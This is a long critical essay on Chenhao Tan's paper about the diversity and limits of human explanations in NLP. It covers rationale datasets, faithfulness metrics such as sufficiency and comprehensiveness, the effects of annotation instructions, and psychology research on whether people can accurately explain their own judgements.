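# Chenhao Tan's "On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations"

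## How human explanations became training data and answer keys, 2007 to 2021

*On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (2021) is a position paper by Chenhao Tan, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago. It concerns natural-language processing (NLP), the field that builds software to handle human language. Tan posted the first version in June 2021 and published the final one at NAACL, one of the field's main conferences, in July 2022. Tan argues that what NLP researchers call human explanations differ in kind, answer different questions, and may be invalid or incomplete even when the person explaining got the answer right, so researchers should examine them before training models on them or grading models against them. The paper contains no new experiment. Tan draws on psychology and earlier NLP work, including a 2020 study that Tan co-wrote.

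NLP models of that period learned largely from labels. A label is the answer that a person or a model assigns to an input, such as "positive" for a film review. Researchers gathered thousands of inputs, had people label them, trained a model on most of the labeled examples and used the rest to test it. The human labels in the test were the gold standard, meaning the answers that count as correct. Labels don't show why an annotator chose them, so some researchers began to ask for the reason as well. Some annotators wrote a sentence, while others highlighted the words or sentences that supported the label. NLP researchers usually call such a set of highlights a rationale.

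### From film reviews to a benchmark

Rationales began as a way to get more out of an annotator's time. A positive review may contain hundreds of words, and an algorithm needs many examples to learn which of them account for the label. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, proposed that annotators also highlight the phrases that support the label, as hints for the algorithm. One of the three marked up 1,800 film reviews, typically highlighting eight or nine phrases in each. The researchers made copies of each review with one highlighted phrase deleted, then trained a classifier to be more confident about the original than about the copy, by a set margin. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. With highlights on only half of those reviews, it reached 91.7%. For most annotators, the extra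 marking roughly doubled the time per review.

Zaidan and colleagues found that a classifier trained only on the highlighted phrases did worse than one trained on the reviews with those phrases removed, so plenty of useful signal lay outside the rationales. Annotators also differed in thoroughness, marking from about 5 phrases per review to more than 11. In a few cases, two annotators marked overlapping text in support of opposite labels; one such passage began "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together". Fourteen years before Tan's paper, the researchers described rationale marking as a noisy process that reflects the annotator's decision "imperfectly and incompletely".

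Researchers' hopes for human explanations grew faster than their caution. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, counted 65 datasets of these explanations, and most of the work they reviewed was only a year or two old. They found that researchers used the explanations in three ways. The first, which Zaidan and colleagues had in mind, was as extra supervision, meaning more human-provided data for a model to match or draw on. The second was to train models to explain themselves, by giving them human explanations to imitate alongside the labels. The third was to score machine explanations, by measuring how much the words a person highlighted overlap with the words that a model, or a tool for analysing it, marks as important.

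Human explanations need to be most accurate when they are used to score models. Explanations used as hints during training can sometimes be wrong and still help on average, but an error in an answer key lowers the score of a model that was right.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) built *ERASER*, a public benchmark based on this kind of scoring, and published it at a conference in 2020. They put seven existing datasets with human rationales into one format, including the 2007 film reviews, reports of clinical trials, and claims to check against Wikipedia. One group of scores measures agreement with the human rationales. For instance, a machine highlight counts as a match if the words it shares with a human highlight make up more than half of all the words the two cover. Another group measures faithfulness, meaning whether the highlighted words influenced the model's output.

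A method can agree better with human highlights yet score lower on faithfulness. DeYoung and colleagues compared two ways of ranking words by importance on the film reviews. Attention weights, which a network uses internally to combine words, agreed better with the human highlights (0.417 against 0.280). LIME, a tool that alters the text and records how the output changes, did better on a faithfulness score (0.187 against 0.129).

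Tan thought ERASER's leaderboard assumed, without saying so, that people can give *valid* explanations and that researchers may treat them *uniformly* as ground truth. This is a little hard on DeYoung and colleagues, who called their leaderboard a "results board", favoured no single metric, and did not claim that their metrics were the best. They also found substantial agreement between their annotators, with chance-corrected scores between 0.62 and 0.85 on the six datasets where they measured it. But annotators can agree and still all leave out the same necessary word. The scores for a model's agreement with annotators do rely on the assumption Tan described, since a model that highlights better evidence than the annotator did can only lose marks for it.

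The convention persists in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025), which still treats strong overlap with human rationales as a good sign that a method has picked sensible words. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation methods, cautions that human-annotated datasets reflect what people expect, and that researchers typically use them to test whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it matches the model's actual decision logic.

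### Scoring the answer key

If human rationales are the gold standard for machine rationales, they should also do well on the faithfulness measures. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) tested this on six datasets. As far as they knew, nobody had done so systematically before.

| Dataset | What the label answers | Average share of text highlighted |
|---|---|---|
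| WikiAttack | Does this Wikipedia comment contain a personal attack? | 19.1% |
| SST | Is this snippet of a film review positive or negative? | 34.6% |
| Movie | Is this full film review positive or negative? | 11.3% |
| MultiRC | Is this answer to a question about a passage true? | 22.9% |
| FEVER | Does this Wikipedia text support or refute a claim? | 24.0% |
| E-SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 25.2% |

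On each dataset they trained four types of model: logistic regression and random forests, which are older statistical methods; an LSTM, a neural network that reads text in sequence; and RoBERTa, a pretrained language model with roughly 117 million parameters that was then an industry standard. RoBERTa is tiny beside the models of 2026, so the scores that follow don't describe how those models perform. But the measures are still calculated the same way, and most of the problems came from that calculation.

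Write $x$ for the full input, $\hat{y}$ for the label the model gives it, and $p(\hat{y}|x)$ for the probability the model puts on that label. The rationale is a mask $\alpha$, with a 1 for every highlighted word and a 0 for every other word. Sufficiency is how far the model keeps its prediction when its input is only the rationale:

$$\text{Suff} = 1 - \max\big(0,\; p(\hat{y}|x) - p(\hat{y}|x,\alpha)\big)$$

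Comprehensiveness is how far the model's confidence falls when the rationale is gone and only the other words remain:

$$\text{Comp} = \max\big(0,\; p(\hat{y}|x) - p(\hat{y}|x,1-\alpha)\big)$$

Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 on a whole review, 0.8 on the highlighted words alone and 0.3 on the rest. Sufficiency is then 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and comprehensiveness is 0.6. Both run from 0 to 1 and higher is better. (ERASER's version of sufficiency is the plain drop in probability, so there a *lower* number is better, which is an easy way to misread a results table. Carton and colleagues also set negative drops to zero, and found that this made little difference.)

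Human rationales did not score especially well on sufficiency or comprehensiveness. On five of the six datasets, their sufficiency was lower in RoBERTa than in logistic regression or random forests, although RoBERTa was the most accurate model. Their comprehensiveness was roughly 0.3 to 0.5 in RoBERTa and far lower in the older models. The scores also did not match what the annotators had set out to do. The Movie reviews dataset ranked second on comprehensiveness, although nobody had told its annotators to mark all the evidence.

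### The comment with nothing to highlight

One harmless comment in WikiAttack reads "makes sense . have a good one". Annotators had to highlight personal attacks, and the comment contains none, so its rationale is empty. That empty rationale scored 0.971 on sufficiency and 0 on comprehensiveness.

To measure sufficiency, the researcher keeps only the rationale, which here is blank. The model had learned to favour "no attack" so strongly that it gave a blank text that label with almost the same probability as the full comment. The probability dropped by only 0.029, so the blank highlight gets an almost perfect sufficiency score of 1 − 0.029 = 0.971. To measure comprehensiveness, the researcher deletes the rationale and keeps everything else. Deleting a blank rationale leaves the comment intact, so the drop is exactly 0 and the highlight is rated entirely uninformative.

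Carton and colleagues corrected for this by comparing every rationale with an empty one. Writing $\text{Suff}(\alpha)$ for the sufficiency of the rationale and $\text{Suff}(0)$ for that of a blank input to the same model, they defined

$$\text{NormSuff} = \frac{\text{Suff}(\alpha) - \text{Suff}(0)}{1 - \text{Suff}(0)}$$

A rationale scores 1 if it works as well as the full text and 0 if it works no better than an empty text. The harmless comment's rationale is itself empty, so the two terms in the numerator are equal and the score is (0.971 − 0.971) / (1 − 0.971) = 0 / 0.029 = 0.

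Across WikiAttack as a whole, normalising sufficiency showed that "no attack" rationales were barely more informative than nothing. Normalising comprehensiveness in a similar way removed a gap between the two labels in FEVER, which the model's own bias had caused. The gap remained in Movie and MultiRC, so it probably came from the tasks or the rationales.

The correction also undercuts the most striking raw result. Logistic regression often had low confidence in its answers. If a model gives its answer a probability of 0.6 with the full text and 0.5 with no text, even an empty rationale gets a sufficiency of 0.9, because the probability falls by only 0.1. After normalisation, the weaker models no longer looked better in general. RoBERTa's low sufficiency was therefore partly due to its higher confidence, and the five-out-of-six result does not prove that people highlight the wrong words.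 The differences between datasets remained, and for sufficiency they grew.

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, later found the same weakness in scores for machine-made explanations. On one set of short reviews, the highest score any ranking of the words could reach was about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 is nearly the best possible for the first model but poor for the second. They found eleven studies at leading venues that had compared such raw scores across models.

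### Whose fault is a low score?

Low scores sometimes result from what the annotator left out. In one FEVER example, the claim was that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The human rationale omitted the album's title, and without it the sufficiency was 0.005. In a WikiAttack comment with two insults, the annotator marked only one. Sufficiency was 1.0, but comprehensiveness was 0.001 because deleting the marked insult left the other in place.

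In one E-SNLI example, the problem seems to lie with the model rather than the rationale. One sentence says a man "sits" on a couch, the other says he is "laying" down on it, and the annotator highlighted those two words. Most people would accept them as the whole reason the sentences conflict. But the rationale's sufficiency was 0.002, because the model had not learned that the two words exclude each other.

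Sufficiency also measures how much confidence a model loses, not how much accuracy. On MultiRC, RoBERTa answered more questions correctly when it had only the highlighted sentences, even though the human rationales' sufficiency of 0.85 seems to indicate a shortfall. The test also feeds fragments to a model trained on whole texts. When Carton and colleagues trained RoBERTa on fragments as well as whole texts, its accuracy on the fragments improved on four of the six datasets, most clearly on E-SNLI. Judged by accuracy, the human rationales did well on Movie, MultiRC and FEVER, badly on WikiAttack and SST, and in between on E-SNLI.

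A single score also doesn't show how the highlighted words contribute to it. A person who highlights the entire text gets perfect scores for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Carton and colleagues therefore deleted more and more random words from each rationale and tracked both scores. In Movie, SST and WikiAttack, sufficiency fell slowly while comprehensiveness fell fast, which suggests that several highlighted words were each enough on their own to indicate the label. In MultiRC and E-SNLI, the highlighted words mostly indicated the label only in combination. With six datasets, they could not tell whether the task or the annotation instructions caused the difference. They concluded that researchers may not simply treat human rationales as a gold standard.

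Wiegreffe and Marasović attributed the two worst cases to how the data were collected. The absence of an insult justifies the label "no attack", and annotators cannot highlight an absence. For E-SNLI's neutral pairs, annotators highlighted words only as a step towards writing an explanation, which contained the actual reason. Wiegreffe and Marasović advised dataset builders to ask first whether highlighting can explain a label at all, which seems plainly right. They also thought a rationale can be valid without being comprehensive. If "great" occurs twice in a review, for example, marking it once is enough justification.

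Their other advice, to avoid human highlights with low sufficiency, is harder to follow. A researcher who applied it by model score would discard the example of the man on the couch. Hartmann and Sonntag (2022), in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, drew the opposite conclusion from the 2020 results and judged the two measures unsuited to identifying which human explanations are useful to learn from. Researchers still report both measures for language models, as in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), but newer evidence on human rationales favours Hartmann and Sonntag's view. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested four small language models and found that a good sufficiency score did not predict a correct label. The score mostly reflected how the unhighlighted words affected the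 prediction and gave little indication of how strong the rationale was.

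## The three kinds of explanation and the questions put to annotators

The uneven scores of human rationales raise the question of what annotators supplied. Tan sorts what NLP researchers called explanations into three types and compares the questions the researchers put to annotators.

### Mechanism, evidence and procedure

The FEVER claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, which is labeled "supports", illustrates two of the three types. The first sentence of the Wikipedia text introduces the album as Puff Daddy's debut, and the second begins "It was released on July 1, 1997".

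A proximal mechanism is a partial account of how the label follows from the input. In the one Tan wrote for this item, "It" refers to *No Way Out* and "on July 1, 1997" gives the time of the release, so the year was 1997. This leaves out what a year is, that 1997 is one, and all the rules of logic. Tan still had to number the sentences before writing it, and took that as a sign that such explanations are not trivial to produce.

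Evidence consists of the parts of the input that support the label, without explaining how they support it. In this example, Tan lists both sentences as evidence. Carton and colleagues examined the real annotator's highlight, which left out the album's title. Linking "It" to the title is the first step of Tan's mechanism, and the annotator presumably did this without noticing.

A procedure is an explicit rule or series of steps that leads to the label. Tan's example comes from a different task, deciding whether two people named in a sentence are married. For a sentence that begins "Tom Brady and his wife Gisele Bündchen", the procedure is to check that the words "and his wife" appear between the two names. A programmer could code that rule and run it on other sentences, which would be hard to do with the explanation about the album.

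The marriage task comes from *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations* (2018), which describes a system that uses a parser to convert each written explanation into a small labelling program. A filter discards as many faulty programs as it can, the remaining programs label new examples, and a last step merges conflicting labels into one per example. The filter is needed because a rule can be easy to follow and still be wrong. For instance, a rule that labels two people as married when "and his wife" appears between their names would wrongly label Alice and Carol as married in "Alice thanked Bob and his wife Carol".

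Tan adapted these types from the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, in *The structure and function of explanations* (2006), who reviews Aristotle's four "causes", or ways of answering a why-question. The efficient cause is what brought something about, the final cause is its purpose, the formal cause is the kind of thing it is, and the material cause is what it consists of. Tan matches mechanisms with efficient causes and relates procedures to formal causes. The other two seemed less relevant to NLP. (The final cause of a label, Tan notes, might be that somebody needed it to train a classifier.)

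Evidence matches none of the four. A highlighted sentence does not show how it leads to the label, and Tan concludes that "evidence alone does not explain".

The match between procedures and formal causes looks weak. Lombrozo's example of a formal explanation is that a carrot is crunchy because it is a carrot. People accept this, but they don't accept that a car has a radio because it is a car, even though they judge crunchy carrots and cars with radios to be equally common. So a good formal explanation requires more than a reliable pattern, but a reliable pattern is enough for a classifier to use "and his wife".

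Tan also describes procedures as instructions, which fits much better. Tan borrows the psychologist Frank Keil's point that a person can operate a cash machine without understanding how it works. Similarly, a program can apply the marriage rule without understanding what a marriage is. Researchers who collect procedures would therefore benefit from existing work on teaching machines through instructions.

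*LiTEx* (2025) supports Tan on evidence. It sorts the written explanations in E-SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, into eight types of reasoning, such as relying on word meanings or on everyday facts. In one item, two annotators highlighted the same words, "sweatshirt" and "tank top", but one reasoned that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. A reader couldn't tell these reasons apart from the highlights alone. Of 1,002 items with three explanations each, all written for the same label, 61.2% had more than one type of reasoning.

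Asking annotators for sentences instead of highlights does not guarantee a mechanism either. In one of Tan's two examples from E-SNLI, "Men in green hats appear to be attending a gay pride festival" implies "Men are attending a festival", and the annotator wrote, "The men are attending the festival." In the other, "Several bikers on a stone road, with spectators watching" implies that the bikers are on a stone road. The annotator wrote that the spectators imply a bike competition, which is doubtful and irrelevant to whether the bikers are on a stone road.

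The E-SNLI guidelines, which Tan reprints, were meant to prevent this. They ruled out explanations that exactly copied either sentence, but the first annotator's answer adds "the" twice and so isn't an exact copy. Annotators were also told to concentrate on whatever was not obvious, but in both items the second sentence nearly repeats part of the first, which left little to explain. The two examples show that such failures occur, but Tan does not estimate how common they are.

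### Do the three types cover everything?

Tan sharpened this part of the argument between the 2021 and 2022 versions. Both include the three types, but in 2022 Tan added that evidence alone does not explain, and advised calling highlights "evidence" or "rationales" rather than "explanations". The marriage rule also changed; in 2021 it required only that "his wife" come right before the second name, which ignores the first person. Tan also added the broader claim in 2022 that the three categories "empirically capture all the explanations discussed in NLP literature".

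That claim depends on some generous sorting. Tan admits in an appendix that the difference between procedure and mechanism can be subtle in question answering, and counts an explanation as a procedure if its purpose is to give explicit steps grounded in the input. But Tan classified the explanations from Inoue and colleagues (2020) as mechanism, though annotators described step by step how they reached an answer, while classifying those from Geva and colleagues (2021), where annotators wrote the steps needed to answer a question, as procedure. Another reader could easily swap the two, and Tan doesn't report how often a second person would sort the datasets the same way.

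Magnifico and Barbu (2025), in *Emerging categories in scientific explanations*, show how hard such sorting can be. They took explanatory sentences from biotechnology and biophysics papers and derived six categories from them: plain causation, causation with intermediate steps, contrast between cases, correlation, function, and practical choice. They then asked 120 people to classify the sentences. People often disagreed about whether a sentence stated plain causation or included the intermediate steps, and agreement became acceptable (0.667, where 1 is perfect) only after the researchers merged the six categories into three.

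These sentences explain facts about nature, not labels, so they can't refute a claim about NLP datasets. They do show that Tan's scheme has no separate category for functional or contrastive explanations. Function resembles the final causes that Tan set aside, and a contrastive explanation ("why this label and not that one?") could be a mechanism or evidence. I read Tan's three types as a useful way to sort the datasets of 2021, but not as a complete theory of explanation.

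### The questions behind the highlights

The question "Why is this review positive?" is too open for annotators, who might name a phrase, describe a feeling or define the word "positive". Researchers therefore ask a narrower question, which Tan calls a proxy question. Two datasets of the same type can use different proxy questions, and their rationales are then answers to different questions.

Film reviews are Tan's main example. Zaidan and colleagues asked annotators for "the most important words and phrases" that would tell someone to see the film. Sen and colleagues, in a 2020 study that compared human and machine attention, asked for "ALL words" that reflect the sentiment. The questions differ in how much to mark and in whether the marked words should support a recommendation or reflect a sentiment. The longer guidelines in Tan's appendix add to the difference, because Zaidan and colleagues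 also told annotators that they need not mark everything and could skim plot summaries. Neither team asked how the good and bad passages balance, although a mixed review often gets its label because one side outweighs the other.

For personal attacks, the proxy question works for only one of the two labels, since a harmless comment has nothing to highlight. Carton and colleagues found that the highlights covered about 35% of the words in attacking comments and under 5% in harmless ones. E-SNLI has a similar imbalance, with close to 40% of the words highlighted when the second sentence follows from the first and 16% when the pair is neutral. Part of that gap may come from E-SNLI's rules, which let annotators highlight words only in the second sentence of a neutral pair.

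Researchers have handled the missing evidence in different ways. Kutlu and colleagues (2020) had people judge whether web pages were relevant to a search. For an irrelevant page, they asked for a passage showing that it had nothing to do with the query, and they let annotators state that the text had not helped. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) excluded neutral items from its sentiment data, on the grounds that rationales for them are "ill-defined".

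Readers often cannot find out exactly what annotators were asked. Tan could not recover the wording of the question for 8 of 18 papers that collected free-text explanations, or for 3 of 5 papers that collected procedures. The first count somewhat overstates the reporting problem, because Tan notes that four of the eight datasets were generated automatically or drawn from existing fact-checking articles, so there were no annotators to question.

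### Testing the wording

Tan's argument implies that asking annotators a different question would produce different highlights, and Tan co-wrote a study that tests this. Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Why*, randomly assigned 332 people to different instructions and interfaces and had them label the same ten film reviews and highlight their reasons.

They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha for labels was 1 on six of the reviews and at least 0.8 on the other four. Alpha for rationales averaged only about 0.3, even among people with the same instructions and interface. A quarter of those who got the Zaidan wording highlighted less than 8.8% of the words, and another quarter highlighted more than 18.2%.

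Sullivan and colleagues first compared six sets of instructions, including versions of the two that Tan had contrasted. The median share of words highlighted ranged only from 8.7% to 13.4%, with no significant difference between groups. They also counted how many people chose each word and correlated those counts between groups. With 18 people per group, the correlations were 0.91 to 0.95, so the groups had mostly picked the same words. With three people drawn from each group, the correlations fell to between 0.56 and 0.65. The words highlighted in a dataset with three annotators per item therefore depend a good deal on who the annotators are.

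The interface mattered much more. The median person highlighted 14.2% of the text when they could drag the cursor across several words at once, and 5.7% when they had to click each word. Everyone in these groups marked "worst" in the phrase "worst movie I have seen", but half of those who could drag marked the whole phrase, compared with 3 of the 18 who had to click each word.

Among people who had to click, asking for "words" instead of "words and phrases" did raise alpha, from 0.29 to 0.38, and the share of single-word highlights, from 46.8% to 71.0%. This complicates the comparison with Sen and colleagues, whose original guidelines asked for "words" and told annotators to click on each one. Sullivan and colleagues instead tested a version that asked for "words and phrases" and allowed dragging. The two original datasets could therefore differ considerably, though not for the reasons Tan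 emphasised.

Sullivan and colleagues also asked some people to highlight words that supported the opposite label as well, which the usual question leaves out. The median person highlighted 3.5% to 4.8% of the text as support for that label. In two of the three groups, more than 70% of people highlighted at least one word for both labels. For example, "interesting" counts in a film's favour on its own but against it as part of "not very interesting". These results come from ten reviews and a single task.

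Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, tried a wider range of instructions on 100 short film-review snippets and 100 commonsense questions. Three annotators highlighted each item after being given the correct label. Four of the instructions were vague requests for "words" or "parts" that "support" the label or are "critical for predicting" it. A fifth, more concrete instruction was to mark a word if removing it would make the annotator less confident in the label. The last two added worked examples to a vague instruction, one with short highlights and the other with long ones.

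The table gives the results for film reviews. The last two columns show how well two explanation methods agreed with the human highlights. Gradient measures how sensitive the model's output is to a small change in each word. Integrated Gradients adds up that sensitivity along a path from a blank input to the real one.

| Instruction | Share of words highlighted | Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
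|---|---|---|---|
| Words that support | 36% | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Words critical for predicting | 29% | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Parts that support | 32% | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Parts critical for predicting | 38% | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Removal test | 21% | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Short examples | 36% | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Long examples | 45% | 0.41 | 0.34 |

Chiang and Lee found no meaningful pattern among the four vague wordings, which fits the result of Sullivan and colleagues. The removal test produced the shortest highlights on both datasets and the best agreement between annotators on film reviews. Long examples led to longer highlights. Short examples were meant to have the same effect as the removal test, but highlights were no shorter than with the vague instruction alone.

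Tan was right that the question shapes the answer, but "most important" against "ALL" was a poor example, because annotators seem to treat such phrases as much the same request. They respond to a test they can apply to each word, to examples of long highlights, and to what they can do with the mouse. Tan recommends that researchers publish their full guidelines. They should also publish the interface, as Sullivan and colleagues did when they released the code for theirs.

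The table also shows that when rationales serve as answer keys, a researcher could make either method come out better by changing the instruction, without changing the model or the reviews. With the removal test, Integrated Gradients scored 0.47 and Gradient 0.42. With long examples, Integrated Gradients scored 0.34 and Gradient 0.41. Gradient scored about the same whatever the instruction, while Integrated Gradients generally scored better when people highlighted less. The results for commonsense questions were different, and Chiang and Lee warn that such findings may not carry over to other datasets.

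### Same label, different reasons

Better instructions can't remove all the disagreement, because people reach the same label in different ways. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) describes a sentence pair on which every annotator chose the same label but agreed little on what to highlight, with an alpha of 0.08. Its interface allowed dragging, which may have added noise. On another pair, annotators split almost evenly over whether "metaphor" implies "simile", yet agreed better on the highlights, with an alpha of 0.43. One thought that every metaphor is a simile, and another thought that the two are distinct. In a related case from *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025), two annotators pointed to something the first text did not mention but chose different labels.

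One person's reasons can also change while the label stays the same. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, had the same five people judge a statement against a photo's caption and later against the photo itself. They compared 850 pairs of explanations from items where the pattern of disagreement had shifted. Annotators kept both the label and roughly the same reason in 234 pairs, and kept the label but gave a new reason in 157. Those who gave new reasons were not being careless, since the photo had supplied new evidence. A dataset that recorded only their labels would show no change.

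## Whether people can explain their own labels

Tan's second argument is that annotators may be unable to explain their labels even if the questions are clearer, for four reasons. On some tasks, they don't know the right label. On others, they know it but don't understand the matter well enough to explain it. When asked to explain their own thinking, they may report it incorrectly. Even a good explanation leaves out most of the steps behind the label.

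### Three meanings of "valid"

Tan doubts that these explanations are always valid, but uses "valid" in more than one sense. At one point, Tan treats an explanation as valid if it captures "the reasoning process needed or used to infer a label". The reasoning needed to infer a label can differ from the reasoning a person used.

Suppose an annotator labels a film review "negative" and highlights "worst movie I have seen". The phrase is a sound reason for the label, but it may not be how the annotator reached it. They may have decided when they read the sarcastic title and noticed the phrase only later. A complete derivation of the label would also have to state that the reviewer means this film, isn't joking, and wouldn't recommend the worst film they had ever seen.

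Researchers need sound reasons from annotators if they want a reference answer for which words support a label, and true reports if they want to know how annotators think. Hardly anyone in NLP needs complete derivations. The first two steps of Tan's argument cast doubt on whether annotators can give sound reasons, the third mainly on whether they can give true reports, and the fourth concerns complete derivations.

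Many datasets were built without asking annotators to report how they chose their labels. FEVER annotators, according to the guidelines Tan reprints, had to consider whether the selected sentences alone would give them strong reason to believe the claim. Rajani and colleagues (2019) gave annotators the correct answer to a commonsense question and asked why it was the most appropriate one. Those annotators were defending an answer they might not have chosen, so they had no decision of their own to report. Kutlu and colleagues came closer to requesting a report by asking for text that supported "your decision".

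### Right label, wrong rule

Tan first uses a distinction from a 2020 paper with Vivian Lai and Han Liu. In an emulation task, such as deciding whether a comment is a personal attack, the correct labels come from human judgement, which the model learns to reproduce. In a discovery task, the correct labels come from events in the world, such as how widely a tweet spread or whether a treatment worked. People may predict those events badly, and a model may find patterns that people miss. Deciding whether a drug works is a discovery task, but the similar question of whether a trial report says the drug worked is an emulation task.

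If someone wrongly guesses which of two tweets spread further, their explanation can't be a sound reason for the right answer. But Tan notes that most explanation datasets are for emulation tasks. Tan gives one exception, a set of explanations from people playing a game, who often choose poor moves. This part of the argument therefore has little bearing on the datasets of 2021, though it would matter to anyone collecting explanations for medical or social forecasts.

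The second step comes from the philosopher Robert Wilson and the psychologist Frank Keil, who in 1998 described a progression from prediction to understanding, then explanation, then theory. Most drivers can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain in detail why it does. Someone who can explain it can probably also predict what would happen if part of the engine were missing. Tan applies this to common sense. People know they should not slap a stranger, but may not be able to derive this from a theory of morality.

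The car is a poor comparison for many labelling tasks, because its engine is hidden, while the words that make a review negative are on the page in a language the annotator speaks. How deep an explanation needs to be also depends on its purpose. "It would hurt them" is a sound reason not to slap a stranger, and a dataset of common sense may need nothing deeper. Tan anticipates this objection and answers that researchers should consider people's limits when deciding what they want from explanations.

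Experiments on how people learn categories support this step better, and *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) reviews several. In one, Smoke (1932) had people learn a concept from examples and then define it. Among those who had learned to pick out the right examples, 20% to 25% of the definitions were defective, usually because, like the marriage rule "and his wife", they were too broad.

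In a later experiment, people wrote down the rule they were using to sort some items, and strangers sorted the same items from the written rules. All the sorts agreed closely, so the rules contained most of what mattered for the sorting. But when the rule writers sorted the items again a week later from their own written rules, their sorts were closer to the strangers' than to their own earlier ones, so they had evidently known something the first time that they did not write down.

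These results support a modest version of Tan's claim, that some people who label correctly will state a wrong or incomplete rule. But most of Smoke's successful learners gave an adequate rule.

### Stockings and job applicants

For the third step, Tan relies on a classic of social psychology, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They asked 52 passersby which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether it had mattered, virtually everyone denied it. The researchers found the effect by accident, after failing to influence people's choices with the smell of the stockings.

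The stockings were identical, so people had no sound reason to prefer any pair. The experiment therefore can't show what people do when a good reason is available, as it usually is in a film review.

In another experiment in the same article, by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, women read a long file about an applicant for a job as a crisis counselor. The researchers varied five details: whether the file described her as attractive, whether she had superb academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated the applicant on four qualities and then said how much each detail had influenced each rating. The researchers measured a detail's true influence as the difference between the average ratings with and without it. Another group, the observers, never saw the file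 and guessed how such details would affect their own judgments.

| Quality rated | Correlation of readers' reports with true influence | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Readers were right only about intelligence, and in every case they gave much the same answers as people who had never seen the file. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions by considering what would plausibly cause a judgement of that kind, rather than by looking inward, and that they get it right when the plausible cause is the real one.

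Each correlation is based on only five details, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Critics later objected to the statistical tests in several of these studies. When they reanalyzed the applicant data, they found that readers had some access to their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson wrote that their studies did not show that people could never be accurate. They had also picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than their subjects' reports.

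Nisbett and Wilson's theory leaves more room for annotators to explain their labels accurately than Tan's use of it suggests. They expected people to report the causes of a judgement accurately wherever a culture sets clear rules for making it and gives feedback on how well people follow them. Their examples were car mechanics and university admissions officials. Annotation guidelines are rules of this kind, so an annotator who follows clear ones should often name the right cause of a label, whether or not they use introspection.

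The theory also predicts which causes annotators will miss. People rarely name the order of items, or a contrast with the previous one, as a cause. An annotator might label a lukewarm review "positive" because the previous one was harsh, then highlight some kind words to justify the label. Nisbett and Wilson also expected people to overlook the absence of something as a cause, such as when an annotator labels a comment "no attack" because it contains no insult.

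### Acceptable reasons for a biased choice

Tan's next example is about college admissions. In *Mixed Motives and Racial Bias*, Norton, Sommers and colleagues (2006) had people choose between Black and White candidates in hypothetical decisions. Participants generally favored the Black candidates but justified their choices with information unrelated to race. Their level of prejudice predicted both whom they chose and how they justified it. A second study found that these justifications also arose while people were still evaluating the candidates, so they were not only made up afterwards.

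Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004) had already described how this works in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, using six studies of hiring and admissions that covered gender as well as race. People inflated the importance of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had. Someone might say that grades matter most when their favorite has better grades, but switch to essays when their favorite has the better essay.

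Each of those reasons is acceptable by itself, so a reviewer who checked a dataset one item at a time would find nothing wrong. The reviewer would have to compare reasons across decisions to see that the criteria shift. A model trained on such data would learn from labels that depend partly on race and explanations that never mention it.

This shows that knowing the acceptable criteria is not enough to make a report true, at least when those criteria leave room for a preference. It doesn't quite contradict what Nisbett and Wilson expected of admissions officials, who apply an institution's rules and are told when they fail to.

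Tan also cites work on implicit bias, beginning with the 1998 paper by Greenwald and colleagues that introduced the implicit association test. The test uses people's reaction times to measure how strongly they associate a social group with good or bad things. Tan reasons that people are unaware of their biases and so can't include them in an explanation. But a gap between someone's score and their stated attitude doesn't show that they are unaware of the association. They may have noticed it and either rejected it or kept quiet about it. Researchers can test whether people are aware of their associations by asking them to predict their scores before they take the test.

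### When people do report accurately

Ericsson and Simon wrote the main reply to the 1977 article. They proposed that people can report what they paid attention to during a task, provided it is still in short-term memory. If asked about something they never attended to, people have to infer an answer, and may well do so from general beliefs about cause and effect. On this account, the 1977 results are largely to be expected, because the procedures led people to infer. Some questions came too late, and others asked people to suppose why they had acted as they did, which doesn't clearly call for a memory. Memory couldn't have helped in comparisons between groups. No reader of the applicant's file saw it both with and without the spilled coffee, so none could remember what difference the coffee made.

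Ericsson and Simon cited studies of card sorting, which resembles labelling, as evidence that reports can be accurate. In a 1963 study by Dulany and O'Connell, people stated a rule before placing each card, and put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. In a 1966 study, people gave their reasons after placing the card, and the reasons were consistent with the placement on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. The 1966 result is weak evidence, and less convincing than the 1963 one, because anyone can invent a reason to fit a choice they have already made.

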